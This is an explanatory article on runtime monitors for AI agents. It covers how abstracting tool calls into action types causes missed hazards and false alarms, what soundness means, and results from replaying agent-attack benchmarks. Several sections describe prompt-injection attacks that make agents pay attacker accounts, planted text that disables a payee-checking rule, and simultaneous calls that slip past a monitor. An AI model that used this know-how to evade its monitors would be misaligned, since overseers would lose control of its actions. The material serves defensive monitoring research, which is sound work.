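# Abstraction in runtime monitors for AI agents: missed hazards, soundness and refinement

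## What is a runtime monitor, and why does it see only a simplified version of an agent's actions?

A runtime monitor is a program that checks another system's behaviour against a rule while that system runs. The idea comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that took its name from a 2001 workshop. Model checking, an older technique, examines every run that a mathematical model of a system allows, before the system is switched on. A monitor checks only the current run. Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that monitoring therefore works even without a reliable model of the system. AI agents usually lack such a model, since nobody can list in advance what a language model will do.

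An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as steering a machine or using software. Agents built on language models act mostly through tool calls, each of which is a request to a piece of software and consists of a tool name and arguments. For example, an agent might make a payment by calling a tool named `send_money` with "Acme" as the payee and 390 as the amount. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software, every tool has a name and a schema listing its parameters, and the model chooses when to call it.

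As the agent works, its calls and their results accumulate in a trace. *AutoSpec* (2026), a method for improving agents' safety rules, defines the trace as a sequence of events, each with a timestamp, an event type, a snapshot of the system's state, the action and the tool's output. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes the messages between user and agent, but leaves out the model's internal reasoning, which its monitors never read.

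A safety rule is a requirement the monitor is meant to enforce, and a hazard is any action or sequence of actions that breaks it. Many rules in use concern one call at a time. Kekatos and colleagues give as typical examples a ban on transfers above some amount, a list of permitted tools, and a prompt to the user before any deletion. Other rules concern the history of calls. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and no payee may receive more than $1,000 a day in total. Whether a $390 payment breaks this rule depends on how much the payee has already received that day.

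### Logging, flagging and blocking

A monitor's placement determines what it can do about a hazard. A logging monitor records events for later review. A flagging monitor raises an alert, often after the action has gone through. A blocking monitor holds the call until it reaches a verdict, then releases or refuses it, so the system has to wait. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) places monitoring methods on a spectrum from completely asynchronous, where the system continues without waiting for the monitor, to completely synchronous, where it waits.

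Agent developers monitor actions both before and after they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each of a coding agent's tool calls before the call runs, while SecurityBrief New Zealand reports on an OpenAI monitor that reviews what the company's internal coding agents have already done and escalates alerts to human reviewers. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, notes that a program can receive a message labelled "before" for every request and still be unable to stop any of them, because no request waits for the program's decision.

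A monitor that blocks a tool call before it runs has to decide without seeing the call's result. The runtime guard in *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, adds each proposed call to the trace as a tentative step with no result and tests the safety rules on that extended trace. After the tool returns a result, the guard adds it to the trace and retests any rule that depends on it, but by then it is too late to prevent the call. For example, if a rule forbids the agent to open files that contain passwords, and only the contents reveal which files do, the guard can detect a violation only after the agent has opened the file.

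A monitor also has to distinguish attempts from their effects, a problem Ferrando treats at some length. Say Acme has received $300 today and the agent tries to send it another $900, which the monitor blocks. Later the agent tries to send $200, which would bring the real total to $500. A monitor that adds up attempts calculates $1,400 and blocks this payment too, even though the $900 was never sent.

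Mistakes matter less when a monitor flags runs than when it blocks actions. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor with five general rules, it fired on 29.3% of the harmless runs in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. They considered that rate acceptable for choosing runs for people to review, but far too high for blocking.

### Why monitors simplify

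Few monitors judge the full action, partly because there are too many possible actions. A payment between one cent and $1,000 can take 100,000 values, so three payments to one payee have 10^15 possible combinations of amounts, even before counting the payee's name and the free-text reference, which have no practical limit. The classical monitor, as Bollig's notes describe it, has a finite set of states, moves between them as it reads symbols from a finite alphabet, and outputs the verdict attached to the state it has reached. Somebody has to map the unlimited variety of tool calls onto a short list of symbols before such a monitor can read them. Some monitors don't need this mapping. MonPoly, the engine that Kekatos and colleagues used, can compare arbitrary payee names across a trace, but it still reads only the fields that somebody chose to pass to it.

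Speed is another reason to simplify what a monitor sees, but a weak one when the monitor only applies simple rules. A blocking monitor adds its own running time to every call. The rule-based monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, against 3.6 seconds for the language model it monitored. Ferrando found that passing a monitor only the header of a 256-kilobyte message took about 0.13 milliseconds, while passing the whole message took about 0.25. Saving a tenth of a millisecond does not justify discarding information when the agent itself takes seconds. Speed matters more when the monitor is also a language model, because cost and delay then grow with every event it reads, as *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) observes. That paper uses a lightweight fixed gate to select which pending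 actions the model examines, so the rest get only the simple check.

Monitors also simplify actions because people write rules about broad classes, such as "irreversible actions" or "payments", and want the same rule to work for a hundred different tools. Each of the five rules in the AgentDojo replay has the form "a risky action of this class needs a matching approval earlier in the trace". To apply them, Kekatos and colleagues assign each call to a class by looking for keywords in the tool's name. In one recorded run, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The monitor's input had two events, an approval and a destructive action, both labelled with the number of the run. It left out the calls' arguments, so an approval to delete one record would have covered the deletion of any other in the same run. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated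 Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, go further and reduce all tool activity to four verbs (read, write, share, invoke), with optional qualifiers. This makes different tools comparable, and the operator doesn't have to inspect anyone's documents.

Finally, much of the context is never recorded. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, recommend recording a tool's name but make recording its arguments and results opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. They also leave out prompts and model outputs by default, because of storage costs, regulation and the need to control who can read them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends much fuller logs, but still with sensitive inputs redacted, and identifies the links that show where data came from as the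 most resource-intensive to record.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a given question. Zhao also examined a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, and found that the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but omit arguments such as the recipient. A payment log with only these fields would not show who was paid, so nobody could use it to check the $1,000 rule.

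Existing collections of agent traces lack the same information. Kekatos and colleagues searched three of them and found no explicit approvals in AgentDojo's 6,899 runs and no real timestamps in any of the three collections, so a monitor cannot check a rule that mentions "a day" against these traces. Better record-keeping would not have added approvals to AgentDojo, because each run contains only one user message, at the start, and the user never has a later turn in which to approve anything. Mishra and Sharad describe a related gap in standard logs, where an agent working under two people's instructions at once can leave an identical record of reads and posts regardless of who authorised which step.

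A blocking monitor has access to more information than someone reading logs, because the whole call passes through it, including the arguments. But to enforce a rule about a day's payments, it also needs a record of earlier calls, and the concerns about storage and privacy apply to that record too.

### The abstraction and its bins

The abstraction is the function that turns a full action or state into the simplified description. Ferrando splits it into two steps. A projection picks out or redacts fields, and a second function converts what is left into the monitor's input. Either step may discard an event entirely. For most purposes, the two steps can be treated as a single function α, which applies to a trace one event at a time. A bin consists of all the actions, states or traces to which α gives the same description. The monitor cannot distinguish between members of a bin, so it gives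 them all the same verdict.

In an example from Bollig's notes, a system's events can have the properties *p*, *r* and *e*, where *e* means that an error occurred, but the observer can detect only *p* and *r*. The observer sees the run "*p*, then *p* with *e*, then *r*" as "*p*, *p*, *r*", so it can't distinguish this run from the same run without the error.

Discarding events can also distort the monitor's measure of time. In one of Ferrando's experiments, the rule requires an approval within the last six steps, and the monitor counts only the steps it receives. If the abstraction drops routine diagnostic steps, an expired approval can look recent.

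For the payment rule, suppose the monitor receives the payee and one of three bands in place of the amount:

- low: under $400
- middle: $400 to $1,000
- high: over $1,000

So α(Acme, $390) and α(Acme, $10) both equal (Acme, low). The monitor keeps one record per payee per day. It records "low, low, low" for a day with three $390 payments to Acme, which total $1,170 and break the rule, and also for a day with three $10 payments, which total $30.

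Not all records are this ambiguous. Counting in whole cents, the possible totals behind some of them are:

| Record for one payee on one day | Smallest total | Largest total | Members of the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | $0.01 | $399.99 | all safe |
| low, low | $0.02 | $799.98 | all safe |
| low, low, low | $0.03 | $1,199.97 | mixed |
| middle | $400.00 | $1,000.00 | all safe |
| middle, low | $400.01 | $1,399.99 | mixed |
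| middle, middle | $800.00 | $2,000.00 | mixed |
| middle, middle, middle | $1,200.00 | $3,000.00 | all hazardous |
| high | $1,000.01 | no limit | all hazardous |

An engineer who saw this table would probably drop the bands and keep a running total for each payee. That works perfectly for this one rule if the monitor receives the exact amounts. The example is useful because the gap is small enough to check by hand. It is much harder to see what a bin contains when its label is "destructive action" instead of "low".

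### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can miss a hazard by letting it through, or raise a false alarm by flagging or blocking behaviour that breaks no rule. If the members of a bin are all safe or all hazardous, the monitor can give them the same verdict without making either mistake. A mixed bin contains both safe and hazardous members. Given "low, low, low", the monitor either allows the third payment and misses the hazard on the day of the $390 payments, or stops it and raises a false alarm on the day of the $10 payments. Choosing at random would risk a mistake on both days. Ferrando proves more generally that if two histories look the same to a monitor but require different verdicts, no monitor that relies on that view can be right about both.

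Both extreme policies are unattractive here. A monitor that stops every payment leading into a mixed bin allows each payee only two low payments or one middle payment a day. A café that sends three $10 bills in one day has to wait until the next day for the third to be paid. But this monitor misses no hazards, given some conditions on what the agent and its surroundings can do. A monitor that lets every mixed bin through would allow a hundred payments of $399.99, totaling $39,999, to the same payee, because a hundred one-cent payments would have left the same record.

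Some monitors can also return the verdict "cannot tell yet". The payment must still be either sent or held, so someone must decide in advance which of the two should follow from that verdict. Referring the case to a person helps if that person can look up the real amounts. If only the bands were recorded, the reviewer has no more information about the amounts than the monitor did.

Monitors also miss hazards for reasons unrelated to abstraction. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer of agents' actions denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task, for instance through an unintended data transfer or an irreversible operation. Some of the other 9.7% may be errors of judgement that a better reviewer could catch. But better judgement cannot help a monitor tell $390 from $10 if it receives "low" for both.

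## When does a simplified view guarantee that no hazard is missed?

A sound monitor misses no hazard within a stated model of what the agent and its environment can do. The theory behind such guarantees comes from abstract interpretation, a way of proving facts about all of a program's possible runs at once. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in the 1970s, and their 1977 paper is its usual starting point. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces the method to Radhia Cousot's idea of computing an interval that must contain a variable's value, instead of its exact value.

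### From traces to records and back

The theory links full descriptions to simplified ones with a pair of functions. The abstraction α, applied to a set X of traces, gives the set of records that those traces leave. The concretization γ works in the other direction. It turns a set Y of records into the set of all traces that would leave one of them. Applied to the single record "low, low, low", γ gives its bin, which is every possible day with three low payments to one payee. One relation defines the pair:

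α(X) ⊆ Y exactly when X ⊆ γ(Y)

In words, the records of X all lie in Y exactly when Y could stand for every trace in X. The general theory also allows simplified descriptions that are not sets, such as intervals. The left-hand side then becomes "α(X) lies below Y", where lower means more precise. For example, the interval from $0 to $900 lies below the interval from $0 to $1,200.

If Y is α(X), the relation implies that X always lies inside γ(α(X)), so going from traces to records and back never loses a trace, though it usually adds some. For example, a set containing only the day of three $10 payments becomes the whole bin "low, low, low", which also contains the day of the $390 payments.

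The larger set is an over-approximation. If it contains no hazard, neither does the original set, so an over-approximation can prove safety. It can't prove that the original set contains a hazard, because the hazardous trace might be one of the added ones. An under-approximation leaves traces out. Any hazard in it is real, but finding none proves nothing about the traces left out. Testing an agent on a thousand recorded runs is an under-approximation.

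Over-approximation reduces precision. Cousot gives the example of a loop that starts a counter at 1 and adds 1 until the counter reaches some number m. Following the counter's upper bound step by step could take very long, so after a few rounds the analysis extends the bound to the largest integer the machine can store. It then correctly concludes that the counter ends somewhere between m and that integer, but it needs a further pass to establish that the counter ends at exactly m.

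Let H be the set of hazardous traces and A the set of records at which the monitor raises an alarm. By the same relation, the monitor is sound, meaning it misses no hazard, if α(H) ⊆ A. It raises no false alarms if γ(A) ⊆ H. The smallest sound alarm set is therefore α(H), which contains every record that a hazardous trace could leave. No sound monitor that uses this abstraction can have fewer false alarms than one with this alarm set, whose false alarms are exactly the safe traces that share a record with a hazardous trace.

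### Two meanings of "sound"

In program analysis, "sound" means that the analysis misses no violations. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, apply the word to monitors in the same way, calling a monitor sound if it has no misses and complete if it has no false alarms. Other texts on runtime verification use "sound" in almost the opposite sense, to mean that every violation the monitor reports is real.

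Both uses of "sound" come from logic, where a proof system is sound if it proves only true statements. In the first sense, a program analyser is sound if every program it certifies as safe is safe, which means it misses no violations. In the second, a monitor is sound if every violation it reports is real, which means it raises no false alarms. Anyone comparing published guarantees has to check which sense applies, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is sound in the second sense. From here on, "sound" means only that the monitor misses no hazards.

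Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound. For arbitrary programs, no analyser that always finishes can be both sound and complete. *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of the method, attributes this to undecidability, meaning that no procedure can answer such questions correctly for every program. Monitors have an easier task because they judge one finite trace at a time, and when they can't be both sound and complete, the usual reason is missing information.

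### When a monitor can avoid both mistakes

A monitor can avoid both misses and false alarms only if no safe trace produces the same record as a hazardous one, that is, if it has no mixed bins. This condition is also sufficient, because a monitor that raises an alarm at every record in α(H) then never stops a safe trace.

Bollig's lecture notes prove a version of this condition that allows for delay. They compare four systems in which the observer can detect the properties *p* and *r* but not the error itself. Without an error, every system shows *p* at every step. They differ in what the observer sees when an error occurs:

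| System | Observations from the error onwards | When the observer can be certain |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | *p*, *p*, then *r* forever | two steps after the error |
| S₂ | *p* forever | never |
| S₃ | a blank, then *p* forever | immediately |
| S₄ | *p* for any finite time, then *r* forever | eventually, with no limit on the delay |

In S₂, a run with an error and a run without one produce the same endless string of *p*, so no amount of computing power would let an observer tell them apart. In S₄, the observer always detects an error eventually, but for any deadline there is a run in which detection takes longer.

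In Bollig's terms, a diagnoser raises an alarm within D steps of every error and never raises one without an error. Bollig proves that a diagnoser exists unless the system allows two runs that look the same to the observer up to step k + D, where one has an error at some step k and the other has none up to step k + D. The same condition determines whether the observer can give an all-clear, confirming that no error had occurred as of D steps ago. Given a finite model of the system, a computer can test the condition in polynomial time by searching for such a pair of runs.

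### Detection in time to block

A delay of two steps is usually harmless if the monitor flags runs for review, but it can make detection worthless if the monitor is supposed to prevent the hazard. For example, if S₁ is an agent handling email, the error is a customer list sent to a stranger, and *r* is the stranger's puzzled reply, the monitor can detect the leak with certainty only after the list has been sent.

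A blocking monitor must be able to make the distinction before the harmful step takes effect. Even the immediate detection in S₃ is enough only if the telltale blank appears in the proposed call and not in its result. Bollig also sets an exercise on predictability, which requires the observer to know some steps in advance that an error is coming. This is unrealistic for most agents, which could still choose another action at the last moment. A monitor that holds each call before it runs doesn't need to predict the agent's choice, because the agent has already made it.

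Control engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s for systems such as production lines. Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988) works out when a supervisor can enforce a given behaviour if it can observe only some events and can switch only some on and off. Its observability condition lets two histories look the same to the supervisor as long as the same decision suits both. Roughly, if the same event could come next in both histories, the given behaviour must either allow it in both or forbid it in both.

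The payment rule fails this test. Suppose a monitor has the exact amount of the proposed payment but only the bands of earlier payments. The record reads "low, low" and the agent proposes to pay $390. If the earlier payments were $10 each, the new total is $410 and the payment should go through. But if they were $390 each, the new total is $1,170 and the monitor should block it.

The designer then needs a stricter rule, and there may be no single best one. One option is to refuse any low payment above $333.33, so that three low payments can never exceed $1,000. Another is to accept the first two low payments whatever their size, and a third only up to $200.02. Each option allows days that the other forbids. Allowing everything that either option allows would be unsafe, because two payments of $399.99 followed by one of $333.33 come to $1,133.31. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems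 and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) avoids this problem with a stronger condition that still holds when permitted behaviours are combined, so a largest permitted behaviour always exists. However, the stronger condition may exclude some behaviour that the original would have allowed.

### Three verdicts

Many monitors give one of three verdicts. In Ferrando and Malvone's *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), the verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace obeys the rule, "violated" if every continuation breaks it, and "?" otherwise. Their example is a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. For the rule that no inspected barrel shows a cut, the verdict stays at "?" even though every event so far complies, because the next barrel might have a cut.

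A blocking monitor that treated this "?" as an alarm would never let an agent do anything. The daily payment limit has the same problem, because a later payment could always break it. It is more useful for a blocker to check only whether the rule would be broken as soon as this call went through. A violation is certain if every trace that fits the record would then be hazardous, and ruled out if none would. If only some would, the case is undecided, and a sound blocker has to treat it as an alarm because the real trace could be one of the hazardous ones.

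This only works if the monitor distinguishes "unknown" from "false". According to Ferrando and Malvone, standard monitors treat the absence of a fact as its negation. One of the rover's rules forbids it to return to base unless there is gamma radiation, and the monitor reports a violation when the rover turns back and the event contains no fact about radiation. If the sensor has failed, that may be a false alarm. Treating missing facts as false can also hide a hazard. Suppose a rule bans emails to outside addresses, and the label "external" is missing because a lookup failed. A monitor that treats the address as internal lets the email through. To fix this, Ferrando and Malvone give each fact two symbols, one for true and one for false, so that a fact with neither symbol counts as unknown.

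### The sound version of the payment monitor

For the payment rule, a monitor can compute all three verdicts from two running totals per payee. The upper total counts each payment at the top of its band, which in round figures is $400 for a low payment and $1,000 for a middle one. The lower total counts each payment at the bottom of its band, which is one cent for a low payment and $400 for a middle one. Before a payment goes out, the monitor adds it to both totals. If the upper total is at most $1,000, a violation is excluded. If the lower total is above $1,000, a violation is certain. Otherwise, the verdict is undecided.

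By this count, two low payments come to $800, and a third would bring the upper total to $1,200. A sound monitor therefore holds back the third $10 café bill in the earlier example, although the true total would be only $30.

*Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) develops a general theory of monitors that estimate a number from above or from below. For a spending limit, only an estimate from above is sound. A payment monitor that relied on the lower total would let every mixed bin through. A monitor can also underestimate unintentionally. In one of the paper's examples, a monitor with a fixed number of states measures a server's longest response time but can't count past a certain number. If the rule sets a limit higher than that number, the monitor misses every violation.

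Extra memory can make a monitor more precise. If the payment monitor had a separate band for amounts under $100, it would count a $10 payment as $99.99 and allow ten of them a day instead of two. It would still be sound, but it would wrongly block the eleventh.

### When events are missing from the record

So far the monitor has received a simplified version of every event. Sometimes events never reach the monitor, because a network drops messages or an overloaded system switches monitoring off for a while. A monitor that ignores these gaps can miss hazards and raise false alarms.

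Kushwaha and colleagues illustrate the remedy with the common programming rule that a program must not change a collection while stepping through it. A program breaks this rule when it updates the collection and then requests the next item. Suppose the record shows that the program started stepping through the collection, then two unidentified events, then an update, then a request for the next item. The last two events break the rule whatever the unidentified events were. If the update itself is unidentified, the record may fit both a safe run and a hazardous one.

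The monitor keeps the set of states that a monitor with the full record could be in. When an ordinary event occurs, it moves each state in the set to the next state. When it reaches a gap in the record, it replaces the set with all the states that the missing events could have led to. The main version of the monitor raises an alarm only when the error state is the only one left in the set, so it never raises a false alarm but can miss violations. The sound version raises an alarm as soon as the error state enters the set.

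The main version misses many more violations when more events are lost. Kushwaha and colleagues tested it on random traces for 26 programming rules. With a 10% chance at each step of losing about three events, it caught between 60% and 95% of the violations in short traces, depending on the rule. With a 30% chance of losing about six, it caught between 15% and 71%. The sound version would miss none, but false alarms can make it nearly unusable. In the data-collection example, any gap of two events could contain an update followed by a request for the next item, so every such gap sets off the alarm.

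How much a sound monitor can allow depends on whether the record shows that something is missing. If the payment log contains an entry for "one low payment, payee unknown", the monitor can add $400 to every payee's upper total and continue. If the log can omit payments without any sign of it, any payee might already be over the limit, so a sound monitor has to block every payment from the start.

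### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

Even with perfect information, a monitor could not enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that see only the steps a system has taken so far and can intervene only by halting it before the next one. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that forbid some bad event that would show up in a finite trace and could not be undone later. The daily payment limit is a safety property. The rule "The agent must eventually refund the deposit" is not, because an agent that hasn't yet paid could still do so later, and halting it would prevent that.

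Rules about information flow fall outside the class for a different reason. Whether an agent's email reveals a secret depends on whether the email would have changed if the secret had been different. Deciding this requires information about runs that never took place, and the monitor observes only the actual run.

A monitor that can only halt the system cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a finite trace can break it, but halting the system does not prevent the violation, since time keeps passing. Halting works if the limit is a number of execution steps instead of seconds. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules outside Schneider's class.

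A monitor can often enforce a stricter rule that implies the one its designer wanted. To stop a program leaking the contents of files, Schneider's monitor forbids it to send any message after it has read a file. This is over-approximation again: the monitor counts every later message as a possible leak, so it also blocks harmless ones. Running several such monitors side by side enforces all of their rules, so a developer can prove each one sound separately.

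### Why every guarantee depends on a model

The ban on messages also shows how a guarantee can fail even though its proof is correct. The monitor has to recognise every operation that sends a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system. The proof does not cover an operation missing from the definition of "send". Abstract interpretation has the same limit, because the Cousots proved their analysis sound relative to a formal definition of how programs execute. Their proof would not cover a program that ran differently.

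For the payment monitor, the model includes at least four assumptions: every payment goes through `send_money`, each company has only one name, blocked payments are never sent, and the monitor finishes processing one call before starting the next. Suppose the last assumption fails and, after one low payment to Acme, the agent requests two more at the same moment. The monitor compares each with a record that reads "low", finds that two low payments are allowed, and releases both. Acme has then received three low payments, which can total up to $1,199.97.

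The model can allow every sequence of calls that the tools accept, without predicting which one the agent will choose. This over-approximates the agent's behaviour, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is confused or trying to get around the monitor, provided that it can't act outside the listed calls.

A generous model of this kind includes many traces that will never occur, and some cause false alarms. Narrowing the model removes those alarms but adds an assumption. For example, if no supplier ever bills more than $300 at a time, three low payments total at most $900. Every possible day in the bin "low, low, low" is then safe, so the monitor can allow the third payment. If a supplier does send three bills for $390 in one day, the assumption is false and the monitor is no longer sound.

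## Which hazards disappear when tool calls are reduced to action types?

The payment monitor in the earlier examples kept each payee's name and a rough amount. Many monitors for language-model agents keep only the tool call's action type, such as "payment", "deletion" or "export", and apply rules to that. The table lists seven kinds of information that the action type leaves out. Both cases in each row have the same action type.

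| Missing information | Safe case | Hazardous case |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The agent deletes a temporary file. | The agent deletes the customer database. |
| Earlier steps | It deletes a record after the user confirms. | It deletes the record without asking. |
| Origin of a value | It pays an account number from the company's payment history. | It pays an account number from a stranger's email. |
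| Elapsed time | It exports data 12 hours after the customer gives a 24-hour consent. | It exports the data after 48 hours. |
| Meaning of text | It emails a patient an appointment time. | It emails the patient dangerous medical advice. |
| Unrecorded effects | It taps "Send", which opens a confirmation screen. | It taps "Send", which transfers the money at once. |
| Other sessions or agents | It summarises a confidential file for its owner. | It writes the same summary, and another session emails it to a competitor. |

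Some of these gaps are easy to close. A monitor that holds a call before it runs can usually read the arguments, and it needs only a clock to check a deadline. Kekatos and colleagues ran the consent example through MonPoly, which allowed the export after 12 hours and flagged it after 48. They had to write the logs themselves because the public collections contain no timestamps. The test therefore shows that the rule language can express a deadline, but it doesn't measure how often agents miss one.

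Effects are harder to recover, because sometimes nobody outside the software can observe them. In *MobileGrail*, a study of safety monitors for agents that operate phones, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) point out that commercial apps don't expose their internal state, so an observer can't verify what a tap did. To get reliable labels, they built a test environment of 32 apps that log the effect of every action. Physical effects can be just as hard to infer from a call. In a scenario from *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the agent sets an autoclave, a steam steriliser, to an unsafe temperature. The only warning signs are rising pressure and the sound of expanding metal, and a monitor that receives only the action type "change setting" has no information about either.

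### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues measured how many attacks a monitor can catch from action types. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly with the five approval rules described earlier, which cover destructive actions, switching off protections, payments, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. No agent ran during the study, so the results show which runs the monitor would have flagged but not how an agent would have responded to a block.

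The runs came from three public collections. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one at a time and end in a harmful step. R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour that people labelled safe or unsafe.

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
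| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | no harmless runs to test |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Each rule raises an alarm on an action *a* when

risky(*a*) ∧ ¬◆ approved(*a*)

where ◆ means "at some earlier point in the trace". The formula refers to the past, but AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. The second half is therefore always true, and the rule shrinks to risky(*a*). A keyword filter with no memory would have reached the same verdicts.

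STAC is hardly better. Its users send several messages, but Kekatos and colleagues searched the text and found an approval before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains. For comparison, they examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must ask the user before changing anything. The user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of those runs. Approval rules could use the history in those runs, but τ-bench contains no attacks to detect.

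When a monitor's verdict depends only on the action's type, its detection and false alarm rates rise and fall together. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 19 of the 24 harmless runs, because ordinary banking is mostly payments. In the travel tasks, where agents seldom send money or data, it flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

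In about half of AgentDojo's successful attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. These early alarms could help prevent attacks, but harmless calls may have set off some of them, because any payment or email can trigger these rules.

Many of the missed hazards fell outside the five action types. In STAC, 136 chains ended in some other kind of action, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar. Adding types would catch some of these but would also cause more false alarms. It would not help with most of R-Judge's unsafe records, where the harm is in what the agent wrote, such as misinformation or someone's private details. About 29% of STAC's cases also depend on the meaning of text, and the monitor can catch these only by flagging the act of sending the text.

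### Labelling errors

A rule about deletions works only if the abstraction labels deletions as deletions. To check their keyword labels, Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand without knowing how the monitor had performed on them. The keywords gave exactly the same label for 47, but missed two of the nine tools that handle money and two of the six that send data out.

A single bad keyword can disable a monitor for the rest of a run. The list of approval words originally included "ack", which was intended for tools that acknowledge a request but also matches "slack". Whenever an agent invited somebody to a Slack workspace, the monitor recorded an approval and stopped enforcing its rules. After the researchers corrected the list, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. The keyword "transaction" caused the opposite mistake, because the monitor classified looking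 up past payments as making a payment.

Using the researchers' hand labels for those 54 tools raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it also raised the share of harmless runs flagged from 29.3% to 43.9%. The monitor detected more payments and emails but still couldn't distinguish the legitimate ones from the rest, because better labels don't supply the information needed to do so.

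### Two identical payments

Kekatos and colleagues give an example of two banking runs with the same three calls: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays the account number listed for that supplier in the transaction history. In the attacked run, the agent follows an emailed instruction to pay an account number that appears only in that email. A monitor that keeps only action types receives "payment" both times, so it can't distinguish the runs. The full text of the final call wouldn't be enough either, because a monitor can't tell from an account number alone whether it belongs to a supplier or a thief.

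The difference lies in the earlier steps, so the researchers wrote a rule that refers to them. It raises an alarm on a transfer to payee *p* when

transfer(*p*) ∧ ¬◆ known(*p*)

A payee counts as known once it has appeared as the sender or recipient in account data earlier in the trace. This splits the bin "payment" into payments to known and unknown payees. In the GPT-4o banking runs, the general payment rule flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs, while the payee rule flagged 70.0% and 24.0%. The payee rule removed almost half of the false alarms but lost about one in nine detections.

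The rates for harmless runs come from only 25 runs. The general rule flagged 11 of them and the payee rule flagged 6. The payee rule also flagged fewer runs in a larger sample of 700 harmless banking runs with many different models, where it did not flag 75 that the general rule had flagged. It could not flag any new ones, because it applies only to payments that the general rule already flags.

A similar rule for office tasks flags emails to addresses that have not appeared in the user's contacts or calendar. It reduced alarms on harmless runs from 15.2% to 10.9%, but detection also fell, from 42.5% to 39.2%.

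Both rules still leave mixed bins. A first payment to a legitimate new supplier still triggers an alarm, while an inflated payment to an existing supplier doesn't. The payee rule keeps one argument and one fact about its history, which is enough to detect this attack but not to enforce the daily limit of $1,000.

### Checking the origin of a value

The payee rule depends on text in the trace, and an attacker can write some of that text. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by planting text in runs that the monitor had flagged. In the most effective versions of this attack, the monitor classified the attacker's account as familiar and no longer raised an alarm in 94% of the banking runs. For the email rule, the figure was 99%.

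The repaired payee rule counts a payee as known only if it appears in the response to a lookup that the agent itself issued. The monitor therefore ignores messages that merely look like account data. The repair restored every alarm that the planted text had removed. It did not worsen results on the original recordings, where the rule still flagged 403 of 576 successful attacks and 6 of 25 harmless runs.

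The researchers claim protection only against the kinds of planted text they tried. An attacker who can forge a matching lookup, or who controls the tool that answers it, could still make a false payee look familiar. The researchers propose three stricter conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must cover the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must need explicit confirmation. They couldn't test any of these because the recordings lack the necessary fields. Some newer monitors take a more general approach, using labels to track the origin of data as it moves between tools.

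### What a trace would have to record

Kekatos and colleagues gave the monitor more and more information about the same banking runs to find out what each field contributes. The last column of the table shows the share of alarms that disappeared when they planted text.

| Information available to the monitor | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms lost to planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
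| Action types only | 79.2% | 44.0% | does not apply |
| Types and payees | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Types, payees and verified origins | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| All of these plus approvals | no data | no data | no data |
| All of these plus times and system states | no data | no data | no data |

The last two rows are empty because none of the 1,545 runs contained an approval or a timestamp. The versions in the second and third rows have the same detection and false-alarm rates. They perform differently only when somebody attacks the monitor as well as the agent, so a developer who tested both on ordinary recordings would see no reason to verify origins.

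Kekatos and colleagues propose that every recorded event should have twelve fields:

- the time, the session and the actor
- the tool, the type of action, the object and the recipient
- the source of the data and how far the monitor may trust it
- the identifier of any approval
- the state of the system before and after the action

Existing collections already contain the tool and the type of action, and often the object or recipient. Most of the other fields would be easy to add, because the software that runs the agent has this information when it makes the call.

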